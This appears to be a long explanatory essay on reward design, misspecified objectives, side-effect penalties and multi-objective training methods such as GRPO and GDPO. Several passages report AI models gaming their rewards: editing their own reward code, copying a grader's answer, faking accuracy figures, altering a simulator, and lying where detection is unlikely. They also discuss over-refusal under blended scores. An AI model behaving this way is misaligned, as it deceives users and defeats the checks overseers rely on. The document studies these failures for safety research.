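This is a reward robot with a more sophisticated depot. Suppose a fitness assistant discovers that its user's step count rises sharply when the tracker is on the dog's collar, which is the counterpart of putting tape on the camera. The user would probably notice that they were no fitter and say so. Unlike a fixed formula, the network could then learn to discount steps that don't raise the user's heart rate.

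The correction works only if the user's reports are honest and well informed. Silver and Sutton note that one can regard the feedback as a single reward that forms the agent's overall objective. An agent good at pursuing that objective would have a reason to raise reported satisfaction by any method that worked, including flattery and hiding bad news. Exam results and medical tests are a useful check because flattery doesn't change them, but only while the agent can't alter the records.

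Byrnes's reply (2025), *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes the proposal for a user-guided reward. Byrnes expects the usual cycle, in which developers see bad behaviour, change the training and try again, to keep working on language models like those of 2025, but is concerned about later agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. People can penalise only the lies they catch, so training may teach an agent either not to lie or not to get caught.

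If an agent gains 1 point from a lie and loses 10 when the lie is discovered, lying raises its average score whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. Clumsy lies that users catch 80% of the time lose an average of 7 points each, so the agent will soon stop telling them. Lies that users catch 5% of the time still gain an average of half a point. A larger penalty lowers the threshold, but lies that users never catch still gain a point each, whatever the penalty.

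### What a network learns from reward

So far the robots have maximised their scores by definition. Most reinforcement learning doesn't build such a robot directly. It adjusts a network after the fact, and Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people often confuse the two. A simple version of the adjustment is

change in θ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's internal settings, R is the return and α is the size of the step. The last factor is the direction to change the settings to make action a more likely in state s. The return determines how strongly training reinforces what the network just did, but the network need not represent the return or try to increase it.

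Suppose a delivery robot learns this way from the depot's hourly score and cannot reach its receiver during training. Training will strengthen whatever behavior led to high scores, perhaps a habit of turning away from crowds. It won't strengthen rewiring the receiver, because the robot never does that. If a technician later leaves the receiver's panel open, the robot may roll past it. If the robot had rewired the receiver even once during training, the resulting reward of 100 would have reinforced that action far more strongly than an ordinary reward of 6.

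Experiments on rats fit this account. Everitt and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which Olds and Milner placed electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a switch to activate them. The rats became so attached to the switch that they forgot to eat, but only after they had felt its effect.

Turner's point also applies to an objective with several measured quantities. If the company uses the formula for parcels, energy and near-misses only to train a network, the network may learn habits that score well in the training streets without ever containing the formula. The formula guides the robot's decisions only if the robot evaluates it when choosing a plan, as LeCun's agent does.

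The argument has limits. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents could plan with a world model that predicts their future rewards, and such an agent would be designed to seek reward. A trained network could also come to seek reward without anyone intending it. A model that practises on thousands of automatically graded tasks could learn thousands of separate habits, or it could learn to work out what the grader checks and satisfy that. The second strategy would work on nearly all the tasks.

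Byrnes doubts that the distinction matters much for safety. If training has made an agent ruthless, the result is the same whether the agent thinks about the reward signal or regards ruthlessness as the proper way to behave. That is true of an agent that is already ruthless, but the difference still affects which situations are dangerous, since a network with narrow habits may ignore an open panel that a reward-seeker would exploit.

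### Models that go after the score

Everitt and colleagues wrote in the 2021 revision of their paper that agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously with their rewards. Language models that write and run code have since gained that ability.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., Anthropic, 2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on, starting with flattery and moving on to altering a checklist. The model was then given a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, despite never having trained on that task. The rate is low, and the researchers had designed the series to encourage cheating, but the result shows that a habit of gaming graders can spread to reward tampering.

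METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research engineering tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 found the answer that the grading software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time, so it had not misunderstood the request.

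These results are strong evidence that models will pursue a score against a user's wishes, but weaker evidence that the models value reward for its own sake, because a model that had learned only to make tests pass would also have copied the grader's answer.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that what a model learns from reward can depend on how training presents the task. They gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it on real ones, where it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in unrelated settings and sometimes tried to sabotage AI safety research. In another version, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The grading rewarded the same cheating in both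 cases, so nobody could have identified the difference between the two models from the reward function alone.

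## What happens when a quantity is missing or a weight is wrong

Adding a quantity to an agent's objective often makes the agent safer, as when adding a near-miss detector was enough to move the delivery robot from the fast plan to the careful one. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under some conditions, leaving out even one thing people value can lead to unlimited losses if an agent pursues the objective far enough.

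### Ten hours for four jobs

Suppose a care-home robot has ten hours a day for four jobs: serving meals, cleaning, handing out medicines and keeping residents company. Each job is worth the square root of the hours it gets, so the first hour adds more than the fifth. If the objective covers all four jobs, the robot spends 2.5 hours on each, and the total value is 4 × √2.5 = 6.32. The total falls to 5.48 if the objective covers three jobs and 4.47 if it covers two. If it covers only meals, the robot spends all ten hours on them, and the total is √10 = 3.16. Leaving out one of the four jobs therefore lowers the total by only 13%.

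Now suppose the robot can also move human staff from the jobs its objective omits to the jobs it includes. Each hour it takes away counts as a negative hour and lowers the value to residents by one point. The table shows the total value for different limits on how many hours the robot can take from each omitted job.

| Jobs in the objective | Lowest level 0 hours | Lowest level −10 hours | Lowest level −100 hours |
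|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16 | −23.7 | −282 |
| 2 | 4.47 | −12.3 | −180 |
| 3 | 5.48 | −2.3 | −82 |
| 4 | 6.32 | 6.32 | 6.32 |

Covering more jobs still helps in every column. With the right weights, covering an extra job can never hurt in this example, because the robot could always leave that job at its lowest level. But when neglected jobs can fall a long way, covering three of the four jobs is no longer almost as good as covering all four. The robot's own score doesn't reveal this loss, since with three jobs in the objective it rises from 5.48 to 18.2 as the total value falls from 5.48 to −82.

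Wrong weights can do as much harm as missing quantities. Suppose the objective covers all four jobs but gives company w times its proper weight. If no job can fall below zero hours, the total value to residents is (3 + w)√(10/(3 + w²)). Once w exceeds 3, this is less than the 5.48 they would get if the objective left company out. At five times the proper weight, it is 4.78. If jobs can fall to −10 hours, five times the proper weight still gives 4.78, while leaving company out gives −2.3. At 20 times the proper weight, though, the robot calls staff away from all three other jobs, and the total is −23.7. If company gets less than about a fifth of its proper weight, the robot calls staff away from it until it reaches −10 hours, as it would if company weren't measured.

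### When the damage has no limit

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute is anything people value, whether or not anyone measures it. People are better off with more of each attribute, but all attributes draw on limited resources. The agent's objective covers only some attributes, and its score rises with each one it covers. If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute outside the objective is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the agent could still improve its score by lowering one of those attributes slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective.

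This need not be a disaster, since the lowest level may be tolerable. A second theorem shows that the result can be arbitrarily bad under two conditions. First, some attribute outside the objective must be able to fall far enough. Second, for any standard of acceptability, the states that are both possible and acceptable must form a bounded set that includes its boundary. Loosely, a state that is too extreme in any direction must be either impossible or unacceptable.

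Under these conditions, there is a highest score among acceptable states. An agent in a state with that score can still raise its score by taking a little more from a neglected attribute. The states with the highest scores overall are therefore all unacceptable.

The second condition usually holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, as in the care home. It fails if every hour is always worth one point, whatever the robot spends it on. The robot could then move hours from company to meals indefinitely without changing the total.

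Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 of each. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the others fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1. The loss stops there because negative amounts also use up resources under this formula, so the example doesn't show that leaving quantities out can cause unlimited loss.

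The model also assumes that everything people value competes for resources. A care-home robot can be polite without giving up any of its ten hours, so the theorems don't imply that it will become rude.

### Remedies within the model

One remedy is to make the agent keep every attribute outside the objective at its starting level. If the objective correctly values the attributes it includes, any increase in the score is then a real improvement. But the agent would have to protect many things that nobody has listed.

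Another remedy for a missing quantity is to let people replace the agent's objective at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing if the agent can be wasteful, because it might ruin a neglected attribute for a tiny gain before anyone could react. The safest choice would then be to switch the agent off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes from neglected attributes only what it needs to improve the others. People can then choose an objective that covers the attributes where extra resources currently add the most value, and replace it before that stops being true.

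Suppose meals get one hour and the other three jobs get three hours each, for a total value of 6.20. The manager gives the robot an objective that covers only meals, and the robot takes time equally from the other jobs. The total value rises to 6.32 when meals reach 2.5 hours, falls below where it started once meals pass 4.4 hours, and ends at 3.16 when meals take all ten hours. The incomplete objective is useful at first but harmful later, so the manager has to step in at the right time.

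Combining the two remedies gives the best result. In each round, the objective covers only the attribute where extra resources add the most and the one where they add the least, while the agent holds the other attributes fixed. If the four jobs start with 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, the first round moves the jobs with 1 and 4 hours to 2.5 each, and the second does the same for the other two. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state. The process requires an agent that can hold the other attributes fixed, changes the world slowly enough for people to respond, and lets them change its objective.

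### How much a safe objective has to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would need to put into an objective to make it safe for a very capable agent. They consider fixed objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them. In their model, the danger comes from the agent's competence. A very capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to achieve it, whereas a robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there.

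Suppose a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid, and its objective includes the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. Both measured quantities look good while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer who noticed either trick could add a rule against it, but could not list every trick in advance.

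The paper's main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that a safe objective must contain. This is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer would have to identify before the agent could reach one of them. If each outcome is within reach in only one environment in a million, the designer would have to identify about a million safe outcomes.

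The theorem assumes that an agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. This is a strong assumption, because a simple concept such as "nobody gets hurt" determines the value of a vast number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that grouping won't help much if the outcomes in a group are all reachable or all unreachable. That seems right for groups of nearly identical outcomes but less convincing for broad groups, since almost any environment allows some outcome in which nobody gets hurt. An agent that understood broad concepts reliably might need far less information.

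They also prove that an objective with very little information can still be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard, as in the care home when meals get between 1 and 4.4 hours. Developers can limit optimisation by keeping a trained model close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early, but both methods also limit the good an agent can do.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

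Research on self-driving cars offers evidence of how well experts choose quantities and weights by hand. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning and studied ten of them closely, mostly with help from the papers' authors. They applied eight sanity checks, which cover the problems in the table as well as loopholes, missing quantities and overlapping quantities, such as separate penalties for collisions and repair costs.

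| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| The reward clearly pays for a way of driving, not only for results | 13 of 19 papers |
| The reward ranks a crash halfway through a trip above staying parked | 7 of 9 rewards |
| The reward demands safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old | 0 of 9 rewards |
| The designers tuned the reward by trial and error | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
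| The paper describes the reward and the rest of the problem in full | 1 of 10 papers |

The comparison with drunk teenagers comes from the crash rate at which a reward makes driving and staying parked equally good. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and subtracts 10 for a collision. A parked car scores 0, so driving scores higher if the car averages more than 10 kilometres per collision. To raise that threshold to a million kilometres, the penalty would have to be a million points. Even under the most cautious reward in the review, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk teenagers would score at least as well as a parked one.

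These estimates are rough, but a factor of 2,000 leaves plenty of room for error. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply, and the calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training.

An untrained driving agent that loses a million points per crash could learn never to move, so a designer might defend a lower penalty as a training aid. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves. Either approach would keep the training aid separate from the statement of what people want.

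The review also shows why adding quantities can make an objective worse. Some rewards included penalties for changing lanes or bonuses for staying near the centre of the lane. These are hints about how to drive, and nobody values following them for its own sake. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Fuel costs can also conflict with safety, but people care about fuel, so they would accept the compromise if the weights were right.

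### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. To study the consequences, they used a small game in which an agent must find food in one corner of a grid and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The reward has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

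The researchers trained agents on 5,196 versions of this reward and ranked them by the agents' true scores. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking (rank correlation 0.07, where 1 means the same order). In a separate comparison of learning algorithms, the same reward led to a cumulative score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. A reward that works well in testing may therefore suit the learning algorithm and its settings better than it represents the task.

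They then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to design a reward and train an agent. Of the final rewards, 83% led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. Of the 22 people who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had tried but not chosen a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

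The most common mistake was to score each condition by how good it seemed. One participant gave −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for only thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry and 1 for neither. The best policy under these numbers is to stand by the water and drink forever, even though their order looks reasonable. The agent gets 0.3 at every step by staying, while a trip to the food risks a run of −1s if it becomes thirsty on the way. Swing weights would not fix this by themselves, because the error comes from how rewards add up over time.

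Booth and colleagues studied only one game, and the participants had an hour each. But a correct reward was also easier to specify for this game than for most real tasks. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger would have been correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added hints.

Designers could compare the rankings a reward produces with those of the people it is meant to serve. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for this, but the metric can mislead if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they really want.

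### How often agents exploit their objectives

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of an agent exploiting a badly chosen quantity. In a boat racing game, the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a hint meant to lead the agent towards finishing the race, but which changed which policy was best, much like the bonuses for staying in lane.

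Today's language-model agents also exploit their objectives. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks they could solve honestly or by a shortcut. The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs. Each model had only a few dozen runs of each type, so a result of 0% could still mean a true rate of a few per cent.

In one task, an agent had to prepare data, train a prediction model and evaluate it. An automatic check looked for three accuracy figures and a file containing the trained model. One agent read the checking code, made up plausible figures and saved an empty file. None of the four items showed whether the agent had trained anything. Testing the saved model on new data would have helped, unlike adding another figure to the report.

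Two models with the same design and initial training took shortcuts at rates of 0.6% and 13.9%. Developers had then trained the second mainly by reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that later training matters, though the two training processes also differed in other ways. Simple protections, such as removing the grader's files from the agent's reach, cut shortcuts by 88% without reducing success on the tasks.

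Some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found the same pattern in newer coding models, nearly all of which tried to obtain the answers to hard problems instead of working them out. A low rate of shortcuts on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about what an agent will do when a task is difficult to solve honestly.

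### Treating the stated weights as evidence

If designers' weights are often right only for the situations they had in mind, an agent should be less confident in them elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent treat the stated weights as evidence about the true ones. They model the designer as someone who tends to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the training setting:

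P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the stated weights, w is the true weights and M is the training setting. φ̃ lists the average total of each quantity when an agent follows the stated weights in M, so w·φ̃ is the true value of its behaviour. A higher β means a more reliable designer. The agent can use this formula and some initial beliefs about w to calculate the probability of each possible set of true weights.

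Suppose a company tests its delivery robot only in summer and leaves ice out of the robot's objective. Weights of −10, 0 and +10 for crossing ice would all have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so the robot has no basis in the tests for choosing among them. In January, an icy shortcut would save 2 points. A robot that takes its objective literally treats the missing weight as 0 and uses the shortcut. A cautious robot scores each route under the worst plausible weights. It subtracts 10 for the ice, which gives the shortcut a net score of −8, and takes the longer route instead.

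Experiments on inverse reward design trained robots on maps of dirt and grass, then moved them to maps where 5% of the squares were lava, which their reward did not mention. Robots that followed the reward literally often drove into the lava, while those that used inverse reward design and cautious planning mostly avoided it, even with only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. The method worked less well when software first sorted every square into a familiar type of terrain, because the robots then had more difficulty finding a reward, based on their raw readings, that led to the same behaviour as the stated reward.

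The main objection to this caution is that it applies to everything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. A robot like this might rarely go out in a city, where something is new every day. They suggest that the robot ask the designer instead, which would be less restrictive but take up people's time.

Inverse reward design also requires the robot to consider the true objective, or something close to it, as a possibility. If the robot's sensor data doesn't distinguish a frightened pedestrian from a calm one, the robot has no weight for fear to be uncertain about. The method further assumes that the designer's weights work reasonably well in training. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the method, because many rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others. But 17% of their participants wrote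 rewards that failed even in the easier layouts.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes software that tests a reward before the agent is deployed. It searches for situations where the stated reward might lead to bad behaviour and shows them to the designer, who can correct the reward. In one case, a self-driving car crashed on a road with only two other cars. The method improved rewards faster than choosing test situations at random or by apparent difficulty. However, the experiment used simulated designers based on the true weights, and real people would give less reliable corrections.

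### Penalties for side effects

A designer can also penalise the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. This is a practical version of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's idea of holding neglected attributes fixed. The penalty needs a baseline to measure change against, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares three such baselines.

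- The starting state. The agent may pay for changes it did not cause, such as shops closing in the evening, and so has a reason to prevent them.
- The world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The agent can pay for the same change many times. A delivery robot would keep losing points for a parcel it had already delivered, and could stop the losses by taking the parcel back.
- The world as it would be if the agent did nothing at the current step. Doing nothing then costs nothing, so the robot can leave the parcel where it is. But if it has already started something harmful, it has no reason to stop it.

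An unchanged world is not necessarily a good one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in this research is used to measure an agent's impact, not its performance. A penalty for all change would also discourage helpful side effects.

Attainable utility preservation measures changes in what the agent could do, instead of changes in the world itself. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it doesn't have to pursue. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

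Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve extra goal i after that action, and a₀ means doing nothing. The agent's reward is its ordinary reward minus this penalty multiplied by a weight, usually after some rescaling.

Suppose a robot could achieve two extra goals at levels of 10 and 8 if it waited. A shortcut across a weak footbridge would break the bridge, leaving the first level at 10 but reducing the second to 3, so the penalty is 5. With a weight of 0.5, the robot loses 2.5 points by taking the shortcut, so it won't take it to gain one extra parcel. The penalty also counts increases, so the robot would lose points for collecting spare batteries that made other goals easier.

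The extra goals don't have to describe anything people value. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), randomly chosen goals were enough for agents to do their tasks in small test environments while avoiding side effects nobody had specified. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports good results in a more complex environment with only one random goal. This is encouraging because the designer doesn't need to know what the objective has left out.

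But the penalty protects only the agent's abilities, not people's, a difference that *Be Considerate* (2021) points out. Breaking a bridge limits what the robot can do next, but frightening a pedestrian usually doesn't. The method could therefore miss the harm that matters most to the delivery company.

The penalty also needs a weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original method gives no principled way to choose this weight for a given level of safety, and no guarantee about how often the agent will exceed that level. The method also requires the agent to work out how well it could achieve every extra goal. Knox and colleagues warn more generally that penalties on impact can cause the same problems as hints about how to drive.

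### Diminishing returns and caps

Diminishing returns alone don't stop an agent from going to extremes. The care-home robot's objective already uses square roots, and the robot still takes every hour it can from neglected jobs, because each extra hour still raises the objective slightly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to any objective that keeps rising, however slowly.

Diminishing returns limit the harm to an omitted quantity if the robot is penalized for using resources. Suppose the robot's objective covers three jobs but omits company. Each job is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, and the robot loses 0.25 points for each hour it uses, including hours it takes from staff. It stops adding time to a job at four hours, because beyond that the penalty exceeds the gain. The three jobs then use 12 hours, two of which come from company. The total value is 3 ×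 √4 − 2 = 4, and it would be the same even if company could fall as low as −100 hours. Capping the credit for each job at four hours has the same effect, because the robot gains nothing from a fifth.

A cap of 2.5 hours would be even better, since it leaves 2.5 hours for company. But to choose that number, the manager must know how much time the neglected job needs, and someone who knew that could have put company in the objective. A cap that is too low prevents useful work, and one that is too high allows harm. Even a well-chosen cap gives the robot no reason to spend the remaining time with residents.

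A penalty on resource use protects neglected attributes only if it covers what those attributes would otherwise lose. In the care home, a single penalty on hours used protects companionship because companionship takes hours. The delivery robot is already penalized for using electricity, but this does little to protect pedestrians, because frightening someone uses almost no electricity.

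## Language models trained on or asked to balance several objectives

A language model's answer can be correct but far too long, or helpful to someone who means harm, so developers often score each answer in several ways during training. Combining those scores raises the same problems of weights, limits and scales as combining a robot's parcel and near-miss counts. Users can also give a finished model several objectives in a prompt, and some models balance them well at first but later stop doing so.

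### From several scores to one number

In a typical training step, the model writes several answers to the same question. A program can check whether each answer is correct and follows the required format. Helpfulness and harmlessness are harder to check, so developers usually score them with reward models, networks trained on people's choices between pairs of answers.

Training eventually assigns each answer a single number, called its advantage. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that answer again, a negative one makes it less likely, and the size of the advantage determines how large the change is. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the advantage is the answer's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.

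When a language model is trained on several scores, the usual practice is to add them, sometimes with fixed weights, and apply GRPO to the total. Older methods also used weighted sums. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) note in *BioBlue* that Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant weighted the helpfulness and harmlessness scores linearly.

When several quantities are blended into one score, a high score on one can hide a serious failure on another. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. Their example is a security expert who asks for code to analyse a vulnerability. They argue that a model trained on one blended score tends either to refuse too much or to comply unsafely, when it could ask whether the expert has authorisation.

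They also wrote 91 prompts that involve conflicting values, disagreement between groups of people or missing information. They judged that only 13.7% of 364 answers from four models handled the difficulty properly. But they did not compare models trained on one score with models trained on several, so the result is weak evidence that blending the scores caused the failures.

### An adjustable penalty for harm

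Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, treats harmlessness as a limit instead of another term in a fixed sum. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) People judge helpfulness and harm separately. One network learns to predict helpfulness, R, and another learns to predict harm, C, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training then maximises the average of

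R − λC

Like the delivery robot's near-miss penalty, the multiplier λ rises while the average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose a blunt answer to a question about household chemicals has R = 5 and C = 2, and a careful answer has R = 3 and C = −1. At λ = 0.5, the blunt answer scores 4 and the careful one 3.5. If answers like the blunt one push average harm over the limit, λ rises, and once it exceeds 2/3, the careful answer scores higher.

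Each answer still gets a single number in each update, but the developer sets a limit on average harm and training determines the weight. Because the limit is on the average, harmless answers can again offset harmful ones.

### Rubrics

A rubric breaks a judgment into items that a grader scores separately. For a medical question, the grader might score whether the answer gives the correct dose, mentions when to call an ambulance and uses plain language. Developers have used rubrics more widely since 2025, mainly for tasks with no single correct answer that a program could check.

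A developer who scores rubric items separately must still decide how to combine the scores. Adding up the points makes the rubric a weighted sum, so three items about tone and one about accuracy give tone three times the weight unless the developer corrects for it. The developer can also keep the scores separate for longer. *APE* (2026) describes training a model to improve people's prompts for image generators. When a second model checks the images against a list of test points, the training method treats the scores as several rewards and normalises each one before adding them.

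Some methods combine the objectives only after training. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) describe one that trains a separate copy of a model for each objective, then averages the copies' parameters in proportions the user chooses. They caution that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, usually two to four. A rubric can have more items than that, which is one practical reason to add the item scores into a single reward for training.

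### When two criteria earn no more than one

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that adding scores before normalising them can discard useful information. Suppose there are two yes-or-no criteria and the model writes two answers to each question. On one question, the first answer meets neither criterion and the second meets one, so the totals are 0 and 1. Subtracting the average (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (also 0.5) gives advantages of −1 and +1. On another question, the first answer meets neither criterion and the second meets both, so the totals are 0 and 2. The average and standard deviation are now both 1, so the advantages are again −1 and +1, and meeting two criteria earns no more credit than meeting one.

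(Liu and colleagues give the values as ±0.71 because they use the sample standard deviation, which is larger for small groups. The problem is the same.)

Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each criterion within the group before adding the results. On the second question, each criterion contributes −1 and +1, so the sums are −2 and +2.

| Criteria met by the two answers | GRPO: add, then normalise | GDPO: normalise, then add |
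|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

A final step rescales the results across the whole batch of questions so that adding criteria does not make the updates larger. Any weights apply to the normalised scores rather than the raw ones.

The information GRPO loses mostly affects comparisons between questions. If four answers to one question have totals of 0, 0, 1 and 2, GRPO gives them advantages of about −0.9, −0.9, +0.3 and +1.5, so the answer that meets both criteria still gets the most credit. But a group with totals of 0, 0, 1 and 1 gets the same advantages as one with totals of 0, 0, 2 and 2, even though the best answers in the first group meet only one criterion and those in the second meet both.

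GDPO does not restore every difference. Liu and colleagues describe three answers, of which two meet only the first criterion and one meets only the second. Each answer totals 1, so GRPO gives them all an advantage of 0. GDPO normalises each criterion separately, which produces nonzero values, but with equal weights these cancel when added.

GDPO also changes what the weights mean, because the penalty for a failure depends on how common that failure is, as with the delivery robot's near-misses. Suppose that half of a group of 16 answers are correct and 15 of the 16 are within a length limit. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and about 0.24 for length, so being correct raises an answer's normalised score by 2 points and staying within the limit raises it by about 4.1, although both criteria have a weight of 1. Under GRPO, the two would count equally.

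### What GDPO gained

Liu and colleagues first trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, to call software tools, using one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Averaged over five training runs, the smaller model's accuracy on a standard test was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, up from 17.9% before training. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. GDPO's advantage over GRPO was smaller for the larger model, at 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

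A simpler fix is to keep GRPO but stop dividing by the standard deviation. With two answers, totals of 0 and 1 then give advantages of ±0.5, and totals of 0 and 2 give ±1. In the tool-calling experiment, however, the smaller model trained this way never produced the correct format on the test, so restoring the difference in advantages was evidently not enough by itself.

The second experiment rewarded models for solving competition maths problems correctly and for keeping each response within 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The table shows results on AIME, a difficult American maths competition. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the share of responses over the limit.

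| Model | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but no model became more accurate than it was before training. Training shortened the responses, and GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO in the process. The differences between the methods are also less certain than they look, because a year's AIME has only 30 problems, and the difference of 2.3 percentage points for the Qwen3 model is less than one problem.

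GDPO's advantage in accuracy sometimes disappeared on easier tests. GRPO was slightly ahead for DeepSeek-R1-7B on two of the other four maths tests, by 0.2 and 0.5 points. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it was ahead by 0.9 and 0.5 points on two tests and tied on a third. GDPO still produced fewer overlong responses in all these cases. One would expect this if normalising the rewards separately penalises rare violations more heavily, though the experiments don't isolate that effect.

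In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to write code. With two rewards, one for passing tests and one for length, the model trained with GDPO passed between 1.1 and 3.3 percentage points more test cases on four benchmarks than the one trained with GRPO. When they added a reward for code that runs without errors, the two models passed almost the same share of tests, with GRPO ahead on two benchmarks, GDPO on one, and a tie on the other. GDPO still did better on length and errors. On one benchmark, 2.5% of its programs had errors, compared with 3.9% for GRPO.

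On the hardest benchmark, adding the third reward reduced the share of GDPO's programs that had errors from 36.2% to 28.0%, but it also reduced the share of tests passed from 48.4% to 45.1%.

These results make a reasonable case for normalising rewards separately when training small models. They cover models of up to 7 billion parameters and compare the method with GRPO, not with other multi-objective methods. Other developers have adopted the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), for example, uses it, with a weighted sum of the normalised rewards, to train a model that searches for information.

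### When changing the weights does little

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a lower weight on length would make the model put correctness first. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Reducing the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

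They say this happens because writing a short response is much easier than solving the problem. In the main maths experiment, the smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dropped.

Changing how the rewards were combined worked better than changing the weight. In a second version, a response earned the length reward only if it was also correct.

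| Response | Plain sum | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |

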